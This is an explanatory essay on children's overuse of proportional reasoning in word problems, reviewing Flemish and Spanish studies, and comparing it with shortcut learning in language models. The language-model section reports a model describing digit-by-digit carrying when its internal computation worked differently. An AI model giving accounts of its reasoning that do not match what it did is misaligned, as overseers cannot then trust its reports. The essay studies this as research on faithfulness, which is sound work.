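# Overused proportional reasoning in learners and shortcut reasoning in language models

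## Proportional problems, and when the rule does not apply

Overuse of proportionality is the habit of solving problems by proportion when the quantities in them are not proportional. Schoolchildren and adults, including some trainee teachers, do this. Educational psychologists have studied the habit since the 1990s, mostly with short word problems, and have used several versions of a problem about two runners on a track.

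Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues (2004) gave Flemish primary school pupils a version in *Students' Overreliance on Proportionality* in which Ellen and Kim run equally fast around a track, but Ellen started later. When Ellen has run 5 laps, Kim has run 15. How many laps has Kim run when Ellen has run 30?

The answer is 40. Kim and Ellen run equally fast, so Kim's lead stays at 15 − 5 = 10 laps, and when Ellen has run 30 laps, Kim has run 30 + 10 = 40. A solver who reasons by proportion gets 90. The solver may notice that Kim had run three times as many laps as Ellen at the first count and calculate 3 × 30, or notice that Ellen's count grew sixfold, from 5 to 30, and calculate 6 × 15. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the result contradicts the fact that they run equally fast. Ellen ran 25 laps between the two counts, and to reach 90, Kim would have had to run 75 in the same time,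 which is three times Ellen's speed.

An older version by Cramer, Post and Currier (1993) uses different names and smaller numbers. Sue has run 9 laps when Julie has run 3, and students must find how many laps Sue has run when Julie completes 15. Sue stays 6 laps ahead, so the answer is 21, whereas proportional reasoning gives 45.

### The proportional relation and its neighbours

Two quantities are proportional when y = ax for some fixed number a. If 10 eggs cost 2 euros, then a is 0.20 euros per egg and 30 eggs cost 6 euros. Most people would get this answer by noticing that 30 is three times 10 and tripling the price, without working out the price of one egg. This works because a(kx) = k(ax), so multiplying one quantity by k multiplies the other by k. The rule does not apply to the runners on the track, because Ellen's laps can double without Kim's doubling.

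The egg problem and the track problem are nevertheless both missing-value problems, which are word problems that give three numbers and ask for a fourth. This format can be used with any relation between the quantities, as the following examples show. The additive, constant, affine and exponential examples come from Van Dooren and colleagues, slightly shortened.

| Structure | Formula | Example | Right answer | Answer by proportion |
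|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | y = ax | 10 eggs cost 2 euros. What do 30 eggs cost? | 6 euros | 6 euros |
| Additive | y = x + b | Bert turns 2 on the day Lies turns 6. How old is Lies when Bert is 12? | 16 | 36 |
| Constant | y = c | 3 towels on a clothesline dry in 12 hours. How long do 6 towels take? | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Affine | y = ax + b | 10 chairs fit around 2 tables in a line. How many fit around 6 tables in a line? | 26 | 30 |
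| Quadratic | y = ax² | A square lawn with sides of 2 m takes 100 g of seed. How much does one with sides of 6 m take? | 900 g | 300 g |
| Cubic | y = ax³ | A cubic tank with edges of 10 cm holds 1 litre. How much does one with edges of 30 cm hold? | 27 litres | 3 litres |
| Exponential | y = a·rˣ | A player's points double with every quiz round won, and stand at 8 after round 2. How many are there after round 6? | 128 | 24 |

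An answer from the last column is a proportional error when it differs from the right answer. The track problem belongs in the additive row, with b = 10.

The first four rows all fit the formula y = ax + b, where b is zero in the proportional case, a is 1 in the additive case, and a is zero in the constant case. In the affine example, each table has 4 chairs along its sides and the line has 2 more at its ends, so y = 4x + 2. Taxi fares with a fixed starting fee and phone bills with a monthly subscription work the same way. Affine relations are easy to mistake for proportional ones because they have so much in common. De Bock, Van Dooren and Verschaffel (2013) point out in *Students' Understanding of Proportional, Inverse Proportional, and Affine Functions* that both have straight-line graphs, and that in both the same increase in x always brings the same increase in y. But doubling x doubles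 y only in the proportional case. A taxi ride of twice the distance costs less than twice the fare, because the passenger pays the starting fee only once.

A quick check for proportionality is whether both quantities are zero at the same time. Zero eggs cost nothing, but Kim had already run 10 laps when Ellen started, so their lap counts are not proportional. A relation can pass this check without being proportional. A square with sides of length zero has zero area, but tripling the side triples both the length and the width, so the area grows ninefold. A cube's volume grows 27-fold because its height triples too. Treating area as proportional to side length is probably the oldest recorded mistake of this kind. *The Illusion of Linearity* (De Bock, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2004) includes among its historical examples the passage in Plato's *Meno* where Socrates asks a boy for a square with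 twice the area of a given one. The boy doubles the side and gets a square with four times the area.

Exponential growth departs furthest from proportion. Each further round of the quiz doubles the points, so going from round 2 to round 6 multiplies them by 16. A proportional solver would multiply them by only 3, because 6 is three times 2.

The table leaves out some other structures, including the inverse proportional relation, y = a/x, in which doubling one quantity halves the other. If 4 painters need 12 days to paint a bridge, 8 painters need 6. Another problem from Van Dooren and colleagues says that 5 musicians play a piece in 10 minutes and asks how long 35 musicians take to play the same piece. The answer is still 10 minutes. Both problems involve a group of people, a task and a time, so a solver can't use a rule about wording to work out that painters divide up their work and musicians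 do not, and has to know something about painting and music.

The probability of rolling at least one six does not grow in proportion to the number of rolls. It is 1/6 for one roll of a die and 11/36 for two. Proportional reasoning gives 2/6 for two rolls, which is slightly too high because it counts the case of two sixes twice. The same reasoning would make a six certain in six rolls, although it is possible to roll six times without getting one.

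Finally, some problems have no exact answer. For example, if John's best time for 100 metres is 17 seconds, how long will he take to run a kilometre? Proportional reasoning gives 170 seconds, but this assumes that John can keep up his sprinting pace for ten times the distance. Van Dooren and colleagues left such problems out of their test because the proportional answer is hard to interpret. A pupil may realise that John will tire and still write 170, believing that every school problem requires a number. The track problem avoids this difficulty because its text determines the answer.

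Researchers often call this habit the "illusion of linearity", where "linear" usually means proportional. In ordinary English usage, as De Bock, Van Dooren and Verschaffel note, "linear" covers both y = ax and y = ax + b. The properties described as linear in the 2004 review, f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) and f(ka) = k f(a), hold for y = ax but fail for y = ax + b whenever b is not zero. Yet the same researchers elsewhere label the tables-and-chairs problem "linear". A pupil who answers 30 chairs therefore falls for the illusion of linearity on a problem whose graph is a straight line. The terms "proportional" and "affine" avoid this confusion.

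### How a method becomes attached to a look

Flemish pupils meet missing-value problems about prices and quantities from the third or fourth grade on, and proportion is the right method for nearly all of them. Van Dooren and colleagues argue that this "stereotyped diet" of word problems often lets pupils pick the required operation from very superficial features, so they get little practice in judging whether the operation fits the situation.

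A cue is a surface feature of a problem, such as its wording or its round ratios, that usually goes with a method but does not justify it. The track problem contains several cues for proportion. It has three known numbers and one unknown, it is worded "when this, then that; when this, then how much?", and both 15 and 30 are whole multiples of 5. A solver who chooses a method or an answer by cues, instead of by the relations the problem describes, is taking a shortcut. When all the exercises on a page are proportional, the shortcut is never wrong, and it is faster than working out how the quantities are related. While the exercises stay that way, neither the pupil nor the teacher can tell that the pupil is using it.

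Pupils can also attach methods other than proportion to accidental features of the problems they practise on. Braithwaite and Siegler (2018) found this for fraction arithmetic. FORRT's *Children learn spurious associations in their math textbooks*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, records a successful replication by Babari and colleagues (2026).

The same pattern occurs in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. One of its examples is an image classifier that recognises cows on pasture but misses cows on a beach, because in its training pictures grass predicted "cow" about as well as the animal did. The paper explains that ordinary testing does not reveal this because developers usually split one collection of examples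 at random into training and test sets, so any accidental regularity in the first is also present in the second. Suppose every star in a collection of pictures is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is in one of the other two corners. A network that uses shape and a network that uses only position will get identical scores unless they are tested on pictures in which the stars have been moved.

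Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to what happens in schools. They imagine Bob, who has learned a history chapter by rote and does better on a multiple-choice exam than Alice, who has tried to understand it. The comparison is reasonable, but their definition of a shortcut does not quite suit word problems. They identify a shortcut by its failure when conditions change, and they concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". That is true of a set of star pictures whose labels could refer to either shape or position, but the facts given in a word problem settle which rule is intended. Ellen and Kim run equally fast, so someone who answers 90 has disregarded a stated fact.

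Pupils may answer 90 for different reasons. One may not know how to carry a fixed difference from one moment to another. A second may know how and do it reliably when told that Kim is 10 laps ahead, but not see that the track problem calls for it. A third would see the mistake at once if they compared 90 with the story, but is not in the habit of checking.

Psychologists who study thinking in general make similar distinctions. Perkins, Jay and Tishman (1993), in *Beyond Abilities*, hold that good thinking requires abilities, sensitivity to the occasions for using them, and the inclination to do so. Research on cognitive biases divides the failures slightly differently. Burič (2023), in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*, follows De Neys and Bonnefon in saying that people go wrong because they lack the relevant knowledge, fail to notice that it conflicts with their first intuition,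 or notice the conflict and follow the intuition anyway. The last differs from a failure to check, since someone can look back at 90, feel uneasy about it, and still leave it. The two schemes otherwise agree. Burič also reports Stanovich's point that a person without the relevant knowledge cannot notice a conflict, because the intuition has nothing to conflict with. Advice to check one's answers would therefore not help the first pupil, though it might be all that the third needs.

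### Language models, and what a right answer shows

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. In its basic training, it learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text. It answers a question by producing a continuation, fragment by fragment. ChatGPT and Claude are chatbots built on such models, with further training in responding to people. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers commonly train it by having it attempt many problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the attempts that end correctly. This training favours any method that leads to the right answer on the training problems, and for some of them a shortcut is enough.

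A model's correct answer of 40 to the track problem doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have worked out the lead and carried it forward. The problem may also have been in its training data, word for word or with other names and numbers, which researchers call contamination; versions of it have been in print since 1993. Or the phrase "equally fast" may have become a cue for adding, as three numbers and a blank are a cue for multiplying. A model using that shortcut would still add if another sentence in the problem made adding wrong.

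A model's written steps give some information about how it reached an answer, but that information is limited. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a case in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled looking up a table entry for "something near 36 plus something near 60", alongside features that calculated the sum. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook procedure of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The sum was correct and the procedure is a valid way to add, but it did not describe what had happened inside the model.

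A model can also reach the right answer through faulty steps. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step of a model's reasoning against a text it was given, 49.5% of solutions with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. Some models had filled a gap with remembered facts that happened to agree with the expected answer, and others had made mistakes and then corrected them. A step is unfaithful in this benchmark if it departs from the supplied text. The addition example involves a different mismatch, between the model's words and its internal computation, so the two findings are separate reasons for caution. The 49.5% figure covers only solutions with an unfaithful step, so it does not mean that half of all correct answers are suspect.

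Geirhos and colleagues propose a default for such situations, adapted from a rule in animal psychology, which is not to credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its performance equally well. This seems a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, but it does not establish that the network used a shortcut. Using the rule without further tests would deny credit to a network that had actually reasoned.

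Language models now prove hard theorems, so the addition of 10 to 30 in the track problem is not a useful test of their arithmetic. It is still unclear whether a given answer follows from the problem's structure or from its resemblance to familiar problems. Educational psychologists have studied the same question in children for more than thirty years, and have developed test items, explanations of the errors, scoring schemes and lessons. Which of these help to tell reasoning from shortcuts in a language model, and which depend on the solver being a child?

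## How researchers test children for overuse of proportionality

Early evidence that people overuse proportion came from single problems. Van Dooren and colleagues report that Cramer, Post and Currier gave the problem about Sue and Julie on the track to 33 trainee primary teachers, and 32 of them answered by proportion. In 1989, Stacey told children aged 9 to 13 that a ladder with 2 rungs takes 8 matches and asked how many a ladder with 20 rungs takes. The most common wrong answer was 80. The right answer is 62, because each of the 18 extra rungs takes three matches, one for the rung and two to lengthen the sides.

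A single problem like this shows that people make the error but gives little information about when they make it. A child who answers 80 might treat every problem as proportional, or might only have found the ladder confusing. Researchers need several kinds of problem to tell which, and children of several ages to see whether the habit grows or fades with schooling.

### A test with ten problems

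Van Dooren and colleagues tested 729 pupils in grades 2 to 6, aged roughly 7 to 12, at three randomly selected Flemish schools. Pupils in grades 3 to 6 solved ten missing-value problems on paper. Two were proportional, two additive, two constant and two affine, and two were what the researchers called "patterns". In one pattern problem, a quiz player's points double with every round won. Each type had an easy problem and a hard one. The second graders solved only the five easy problems, which they received both in writing and aloud.

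Pupils often get word problems wrong because they have trouble reading them, so the researchers kept the wording of all ten problems as similar as they could. If pupils solve the proportional problems but fail others that are just as readable, reading is an unlikely cause. The researchers also controlled the size of the numbers, the complexity of the calculations and the use of drawings. Otherwise, a high error rate on the affine problems might only mean that they needed harder sums. The problems came in random order so that tiredness, or an idea picked up from one problem, would not always affect the same later problem.

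The researchers scored each answer by the pupil's method and ignored arithmetic mistakes. A pupil who tried to calculate 3 × 10 chairs and wrote 33 was marked as making a proportional error, and a pupil who reasoned correctly but miscalculated was marked correct. All other answers, including blanks, counted as "other errors".

Textbooks usually phrase proportional problems as "When this, then that", so using this wording throughout adds a cue for proportion to the eight problems in which proportion is wrong. That suited the researchers, who were looking for pupils who follow such cues. But the error rates are for problems made to resemble proportional ones, and are not an estimate of how often children misuse proportion in general.

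### More skill and more errors

The table gives the results in percent. The last column shows averages of the published figures for the four easy non-proportional problems, the only ones that every grade solved.

| Grade | Right answers to proportional problems | Proportional errors on all eight other problems | Proportional errors on the four easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.2 (easy problem only) | not tested | 24.1 |
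| 3 | 53.9 | 29.3 | 35.2 |
| 4 | 73.7 | 37.5 | 41.5 |
| 5 | 90.3 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| 6 | 94.9 | 39.1 | 41.8 |

Van Dooren and colleagues report that proportional errors rose from 24.1% in grade 2 to 46.1% in grade 5, then fell to 39.1% in grade 6. The grade 2 figure covers only easy problems, while the other two cover both easy and hard ones. On easy problems alone, the pattern is much the same, and the error rate doubles between grades 2 and 5.

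Pupils therefore made more proportional errors as they got better at proportional problems. By grade 6, almost all of them could solve a proportional problem, but they still gave the proportional answer to about two in five problems where it was wrong. A test with only proportional problems would have shown steady progress and missed these errors.

### Why some problems mislead more than others

The averages conceal very large differences between problems. These are the percentages of pupils who made the proportional error on seven of the eight non-proportional problems:

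| Problem | Structure | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages (easy) | Additive | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 12.6 |
| Track (hard) | Additive | – | 4.6 | 17.0 | 35.8 | 50.3 |
| Towels (easy) | Constant | 41.7 | 59.2 | 72.6 | 82.4 | 70.1 |
| Musicians (hard) | Constant | – | 35.4 | 49.6 | 72.1 | 41.3 |
| Tables (easy) | Affine | 37.1 | 46.1 | 57.8 | 64.9 | 61.1 |
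| Locomotive (hard) | Affine | – | 32.3 | 37.0 | 39.4 | 31.7 |
| Quiz (hard) | Exponential | – | 21.5 | 36.4 | 29.1 | 22.2 |

The towels problem misled the most pupils. More than four fifths of the fifth graders concluded that six towels take 24 hours to dry, twice as long as three. The right answer, 12 hours, is already in the text, so there is nothing to calculate. Van Dooren and colleagues call the constant problems the most atypical in the test, which may be why they are so misleading. A pupil who expects to calculate something can easily find a proportional calculation, and the structure of the problem suggests no other.

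The musicians problem has the same structure. The correct answer is 10 minutes, and the proportional answer is 70. In grade 5, nearly as many pupils made the proportional error on this problem as on the towels problem, but the error rate was 31 percentage points lower in grade 6, compared with 12 points lower for the towels. Perhaps the older pupils noticed that a ten-minute piece doesn't last over an hour when a larger group plays it. Twenty-four hours is a believable drying time for towels, so pupils who check that answer against experience have less reason to doubt it. The study didn't test this explanation.

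The locomotive problem is affine, like the one about chairs around a line of tables, because part of the total is fixed. A 12 m locomotive pulling 4 carriages makes a train 52 m long. Each carriage adds 10 m, so the train is 92 m long with 8 carriages, while proportional reasoning gives 104 m. The locomotive problem misled far fewer pupils than the table problem, although it is the harder version. This is probably because its text gives the fixed part as a number, whereas pupils have to work out that there are two chairs at the ends of the line of tables. With the 12 m, the problem also has four given numbers instead of three, so it looks less like the usual missing-value problem.

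The two additive problems differ in a similar way. Children know from their own families that an age gap, like the one between Bert and Lies, stays the same. In the running problem, they have to infer the constant gap from the statement that Ellen and Kim run equally fast.

A low rate of proportional errors can also mean that a problem is too hard. Only about 15% of pupils in grades 4 to 6 solved the quiz problem correctly (128 points), and most of the others made errors that weren't proportional. Fewer sixth graders made proportional errors on the quiz problem than on the track problem, but this doesn't show that they understood doubling better than a head start.

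The problems also differ in how their error rates grew. In grade 3, 68.5% of pupils solved the easy proportional problem and 59.2% made the proportional error on the towels problem, or 86% as many. In grade 5 the figures were 93.9% and 82.4%, or 88% as many. The towels error therefore spread at almost the same pace as the ability to solve an easy proportional problem. On the track problem, the proportional error was 12% as common as a correct answer to the hard proportional problem in grade 3, and 54% as common in grade 6. Growing skill with proportion can't explain all of that increase, so some pupils must have been moving away from other methods.

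### Older pupils, enlarged figures and dice

The researchers then tested secondary school pupils too, and in 2005 they published results for 1,062 pupils in grades 2 to 8. Proportional errors increased up to grade 5. From grade 6 on, pupils more often distinguished proportional problems from non-proportional ones, although eighth graders still made many errors. The larger sample probably includes the original 729 pupils because, according to the 2004 paper, the team was already using the same test in grades 7 and 8. If so, the 2005 results extend the first study but do not independently confirm it.

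Pupils this age do much worse when the problems are about area. *The Predominance of the Linear Model in Secondary School Students' Solutions* (De Bock, Verschaffel and Janssens, 1998) describes two studies with problems about enlarged figures. In the first, 120 pupils aged 12 and 13 from one Flemish secondary school solved six problems about lengths, which are proportional, and six about areas, which are not. In one length problem, a farmer needs 4 days to dig a ditch around a square pasture with sides of 100 m. A pasture with sides of 300 m takes 12 days, because the perimeter triples. In one area problem, a farmer needs 8 hours to fertilise a square field with sides of 200 m. A field with sides of 600 m takes 72 hours because it has nine times the area, but a pupil who reasons proportionally would answer 24.

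Over two rounds of testing, the pupils solved 92% of the length problems and 2% of the area problems. The researchers examined 300 of the wrong answers to area problems and traced 95% of them to proportional reasoning. Pavlin-Bernardić and Mateša (2012) report in *Illusion of linearity in area and volume problems* that more than 80% of pupils answered 24 hours on the fertilising problem.

The second study used the same problems with 222 pupils aged 15 and 16 at the same school. By this age Flemish pupils have studied similar figures and several non-proportional functions, including quadratic ones. The pupils in the study solved 93% of the length problems and 17% of the area problems.

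Each study included problems about squares, circles and irregular shapes such as the map of Belgium. The older pupils solved 30% of the area problems about squares, 17% of those about circles and 4% of those about irregular shapes. Tripling all the lengths of any shape multiplies its area by nine, but very few pupils used this general rule. In 90% of the right answers about squares, they calculated both areas with the formula for a square and compared them. They had no such formula for the outline of Belgium, so they nearly always reasoned proportionally. A test that used only squares would have made the pupils seem to understand more than they did.

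De Bock, Verschaffel and Janssens also tested whether drawings make the error less likely. Two weeks after the first test, the younger pupils took a second one. One group had to sketch each problem, another received correct drawings, and a third worked as before. No group improved significantly. The pupils who had to sketch did so for fewer than half of the area problems, and those given drawings marked only 6% of them.

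Among the older pupils, those who drew were more successful. In the group that had to sketch, pupils solved 25% of the area problems for which they made a drawing and 7% of those for which they didn't. The researchers suspect that the drawing usually came before the insight, because pupils without instructions drew about as often for length problems as for area problems. But careful pupils may both draw more and make fewer mistakes. Telling the older pupils to draw also didn't significantly improve their results overall.

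People also overuse proportion when they reason about probability. Van Dooren and colleagues report that many pupils in grades 10 and 12, and even university students, believe that rolling a die four times instead of twice doubles the chance of getting at least one six. The chance rises from about 31% to 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%, which is less than double. These participants compared two chances and did not have to calculate a missing number, so the missing-value format cannot be the only cause of the error.

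### Proportional problems as controls, and fillers

All these tests include problems that proportional reasoning solves correctly, partly to check that pupils can use the method. If the 12-year-olds had failed on the ditch problem as well as the fertiliser problem, their errors might have come from weak arithmetic or from not trying. Their 92% success on the length problems makes that very unlikely.

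The other reason to include proportional problems is that a pupil may use the right method for a non-proportional problem without seeing why it is right. If a test has only problems like the one about the track, a pupil who always adds will get full marks, and so will a pupil who understands the situation. Proportional problems separate the two, because the first pupil will wrongly add there as well.

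Many pupils add whether or not the problem calls for it. Fernández, Llinares and colleagues (2010), in *Proportional Reasoning*, gave 755 Spanish pupils in grades 4 to 10 a test with four proportional and four additive problems. In one problem, Peter and Tom are loading boxes into a truck. Tom has loaded 160 boxes when Peter has loaded 40, and pupils must find how many Tom has loaded when Peter has loaded 80. In the proportional version, "They started together but Tom loads faster", so the answer is 320. In the additive version, "They load equally fast but Peter started later", so the answer is 200. The two versions form a matched pair, meaning they look nearly identical but need different methods or answers.

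Both versions have the same numbers, people and question about the boxes, so only the one sentence that differs can justify a change of method. This matching is stricter than in the Flemish test, where the additive and proportional problems had similar wording but different stories. Fernández and colleagues spread the versions over eight parallel tests.

In grade 4, pupils used an additive method for 53.1% of the additive problems and 50.8% of the proportional ones. The difference, 2.3 percentage points, is their selectivity, which measures how much more often a solver uses the special method, here the additive one, where it is needed than where it is not. In grade 10, the figures were 30.1% and 21.1%. The older pupils were right less often on the additive problems, but their selectivity was higher, at 9 points. That was still low, and they used proportional methods for 71.4% of the proportional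 problems and 63.5% of the additive ones.

Only 4.6% of the Flemish third graders made the proportional error on the track problem, but these results suggest that some of the others may have added out of habit. Van Dooren and colleagues' tables do not show whether this happened, because they do not give the number of pupils who wrongly added on the proportional problems.

Proportional problems can also reveal over-correction, the mistake of using a non-proportional method on a proportional problem. De Bock, Verschaffel and Janssens found that the 15- and 16-year-olds solved 97% of the length problems about irregular shapes but only 90% of those about squares, where they had done best on area. Their errors on length problems usually came from treating the problem as non-proportional. Some had evidently learned that enlarging a square can involve more than simple multiplication, but not when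 it does. A researcher who counted only the area problems would have recorded the improvement on squares and missed these errors.

The same risk exists with language models. A model might have learned to treat familiar-looking word problems as tricks. It would do very well on a test made up entirely of trick problems, and its errors would show up only on ordinary ones.

Fillers are problems that don't count towards the result. Fernández and colleagues used four, written in the same style as the other problems. In one, John scores 850 points in a computer game, Sam scores 320 fewer, and pupils must find Sam's score. The fillers added variety so that pupils would not give stereotyped replies or learn from one problem how to solve the next. A pupil who meets eight problems in a row about people who start together or work equally fast may compare them and notice that the difference matters, and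 the test would then partly measure what the pupil had learned while taking it.

The 1998 tests had three fillers among fifteen problems. Van Dooren and colleagues mention no fillers in their 2004 paper, although their five structures provided some variety. Fillers matter for a language model only when it receives several problems in one conversation, because otherwise it has no earlier problems to compare with the current one.

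### What the matching leaves uncontrolled

The Flemish cross-grade test had only two problems for each structure, each with its own story, so it's hard to separate the effect of a structure from the effect of a story. In grade 6, results on the towel problem and the musician problem differed by 29 percentage points, although the same formula fits both. The comparison between easy and hard versions has the same weakness, because the researchers changed the story along with the difficulty. To measure the effect of the constant structure itself, they would have needed many stories about quantities that stay the same.

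Each percentage is also imprecise, because each grade had about 146 pupils and each pupil solved each problem once. A percentage near 50 could be about 8 points too high or too low by chance, and possibly more, since pupils in the same class tend to resemble each other. Chance could therefore explain differences of a few points in the table, but not the large ones. Each grade also had different children, so the figures do not show how any child developed from one year to the next.

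A subtler problem is that the choice of numbers affects how well pupils do. The ratios in the track problem are whole numbers. *Proportional reasoning* (Van Dooren, Vamvakoussi and Verschaffel, 2018) compares two other versions. In the first, Ellen has run 4 laps when Kim has run 8, and pupils must find Kim's total when Ellen has run 12. In the second, the numbers are 4, 6 and 10. Pupils do better on the second version, where multiplying would involve a factor of 1.5 or 2.5. Finding the right answer takes no more effort than in the first version, since Kim is 2 laps ahead and reaches 12.

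The Flemish researchers later varied the numbers in a test for 508 pupils in grades 4 to 6. Fourth graders wrongly used proportion much more often when the ratios were whole numbers. The effect was smaller in grade 5 and had disappeared by grade 6. The problems quoted from the 2004 test all have convenient ratios, so more awkward numbers would probably have lowered the error rates for fourth graders but made little difference for sixth graders.

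The ages at which children make these errors also depend on what their schools teach. In Flanders, proportional errors peaked in grade 5, when lessons and textbooks are full of proportional problems. The Spanish sixth graders used proportional methods for only 13% of the additive problems and hardly more of the proportional ones. In the Spanish sample, proportional errors became common later, together with the "rule of three", in which pupils multiply two of the given numbers and divide by the third. No pupil used this rule before grade 8, but by grade 10 pupils applied it to 54.1% of the proportional problems and 49.6% of the additive ones. The two tests differ in their problems and numbers, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but proportional errors do not always peak at age ten or eleven.

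## Why learners reach for proportionality, and what corresponds to it in language models

Schooling affects when proportional errors appear, but a written test does not show how a pupil arrives at one. Researchers have proposed three main causes: proportion comes to mind quickly and seems obvious, years of similar exercises tie it to certain cues, and pupils hold beliefs about school problems that stop them from questioning the result. Each cause has a possible counterpart in language models, but the evidence is uneven.

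### Simplicity and speed

The Flemish researchers interviewed 40 pupils individually to find out how they arrive at proportional answers. Half were aged 12 or 13 and half were 15 or 16. Each pupil thought aloud while solving a problem about an enlarged figure. In one version, Bart needs 6 ml of paint for a Father Christmas 56 cm high and wants to paint a larger one of the same shape, 168 cm high. The larger figure is three times as high and three times as wide, so it takes nine times as much paint, or 54 ml. Proportional reasoning gives 18 ml.

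Only two of the 40 pupils solved the problem, although it came with drawings of both figures. The others reasoned by proportion. The interviewer then offered these 38 up to four hints, each stronger than the last, and let them change their answer after each one.

| What the pupil had just seen or heard | Pupils who then gave the right answer |
|---|---|
| The problem and drawings alone | 2 |
| A table in which equal numbers of (invented) pupils chose 18 ml and 54 ml | 2 |
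| An invented pupil's argument that the width triples too | 14 |
| Drawings with a rectangle around each figure | 9 |
| Questions about the areas of the rectangles and figures | 5 |
| Never gave the right answer | 8 |

Most pupils were confident in their first answer. Twenty rated it as certainly right and 16 as probably right. The two who had solved the problem were not among the 20. Pupils who had answered 18 ml struggled to explain why, beyond insisting that it was logical. After seeing the table, 13 of them worked out that 54 came from multiplying by nine, or by three twice, and concluded that the other pupils had made a mistake.

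For many pupils, proportion seemed to need no justification. Others argued that if the height and width both triple, everything triples, including the paint. Some did not know that an enlargement changes height and width by the same factor, or did not accept that the amount of paint depends on area. Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues (2005) therefore attribute the errors to several closely related factors, including gaps in pupils' knowledge of geometry.

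An answer can seem obvious and still take time to reach. The pupils who reasoned by proportion took 97 seconds on average, although a few who struggled with the calculator or reread the problem raised the average. Psychologists in Leuven tested the role of speed directly in two experiments with university students. They started from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slower analysis that uses working memory, the limited capacity to hold and process information. If proportional errors come from automatic thinking, people should make more of them when time or working memory is short.

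In the first experiment, 167 students solved six proportional and six additive problems, including the one about Ellen and Kim. Some had unlimited time, and the others had 17 seconds per problem, the median time that proportional errors had taken in a pilot with no time limit. Under the limit, correct answers to additive problems fell from 62% to 43%, and most of the wrong answers were proportional. Correct answers to proportional problems also fell, from 97% to 86%, so the general effects of rushing probably account for part of the 19-point drop on additive problems.

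The second experiment avoids this difficulty. Before each problem, students saw a pattern of dots for one second, which they had to reproduce after answering. One group had to remember complicated patterns, and the other had to remember three dots in a line. The complicated patterns raised the share of proportional errors on additive problems from 22% to 34% but did not affect results on proportional problems. Its weakness is that the researchers excluded 53 of the 148 students for reproducing the dots poorly, since those students might not have been trying to remember them.

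Together, the experiments are good evidence that avoiding proportional reasoning on an additive problem takes time and attention, but they do not show that most errors come from lacking either. Students with unlimited time still got 38% of the additive problems wrong, even though university students can add 10 to 30. Many of them presumably saw no reason to look for another method.

It is also unclear in what sense proportion is simple. The correct formula for the track problem, y = x + 10, and the proportional formula, y = 3x, each contain one fixed number. A constant relation, as in the towels problem, is simpler than either, yet that problem misled more Flemish pupils than any other on the test. A preference for the simplest function would have led them to the right answer. Pupils more likely find proportion simple because it is the procedure they know best.

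The same objection applies to a possible counterpart in language models called "simplicity bias", a tendency of neural networks to learn simpler functions when several fit the training data. This bias might explain why a network sorts stars from moons by position when shape would work too. It would not explain an answer of 90 to the track problem, because multiplying by 3 is no simpler than adding 10. That answer would have to come from a more specific default, such as assuming that quantities grow in proportion unless the text rules it out.

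Researchers have tested whether children in grades 3 to 6 prefer additive or multiplicative relations by default, using arrow schemes with three numbers and a blank. The schemes had no accompanying story, so both kinds of relation fit. Some children preferred the multiplicative relation, while others, mainly younger ones, preferred the additive one. The same schemes could show which relation a language model uses by default when both fit.

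A model's nearest equivalent to a time limit is a limit on how many steps it may write before answering. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each fragment of text, so answering at once uses much less computation than writing a page of working first. If the analogy with the students holds, a tight limit should produce more proportional errors on additive problems and leave proportional problems mostly unaffected. The analogy is imperfect, though, because cutting a model's working short removes part of the process that produces the answer, whereas the students with dots to remember could still carry out every step.

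### Practice and cues

In a Flemish study of 325 pupils in grades 3 to 6, the youngest pupils overused proportional reasoning least, which is evidence against the idea that proportion is naturally obvious. The pupils solved missing-value problems, half of them additive and half proportional. In half of the problems, the ratios between the given numbers were whole numbers.

This design can distinguish between pupils who would get the same total score. The table shows what four imaginary pupils would get right if each followed one rule throughout and made no careless errors.

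| The pupil's rule | Proportional, whole ratios | Proportional, other ratios | Additive, whole ratios | Additive, other ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always add | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Always use proportion | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Use proportion if the ratios are whole, otherwise add | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Follow the relation in the text | Right | Right | Right | Right |

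The first three pupils would all score 50%. The one who goes by the ratios would also score 50% on each type of problem. That could easily be mistaken for partial understanding, but this pupil ignores what the text says about the quantities.

Real pupils showed all three of these habits. Younger pupils tended to add "anywhere", older ones tended to use proportion "anywhere", and many in between switched methods depending on the numbers. Degrande, Verschaffel and Van Dooren (2020) point out that children at this intermediate stage make both kinds of error. They also note that wrongly adding is most typical of younger children, who have had little teaching about multiplicative relations, but still occurs after such teaching.

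The method pupils try first changes during primary school, in the same years that they practise proportion. This fits the idea that practice makes proportion seem obvious. But age and schooling increase together, so the study cannot separate the effect of lessons from that of growing up. Proportional errors begin later in Spain, which is better evidence for the role of lessons.

In the test described earlier, 508 pupils met both kinds of ratio. *Students' Overuse of Proportionality on Missing-Value Problems* (Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues, 2009) reports that when the ratios were awkward, removing a cue to use proportion, pupils did worse on proportional problems and used proportion less on the others. They gave more right answers only on additive problems. On the remaining non-proportional problems, they made some other mistake instead. Even the gain on additive problems may come from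 pupils who add whenever multiplication looks awkward.

The missing-value format is also a cue. The Flemish researchers gave some secondary school pupils problems about enlarged figures in the usual missing-value form. They gave others the same problems as comparisons, such as how many times as long it takes to fertilise a field whose side is three times as long. Pupils solved 23% of the non-proportional problems in the missing-value form and 41% in the comparison form, so the format matters, but more than half of the answers were still wrong without it.

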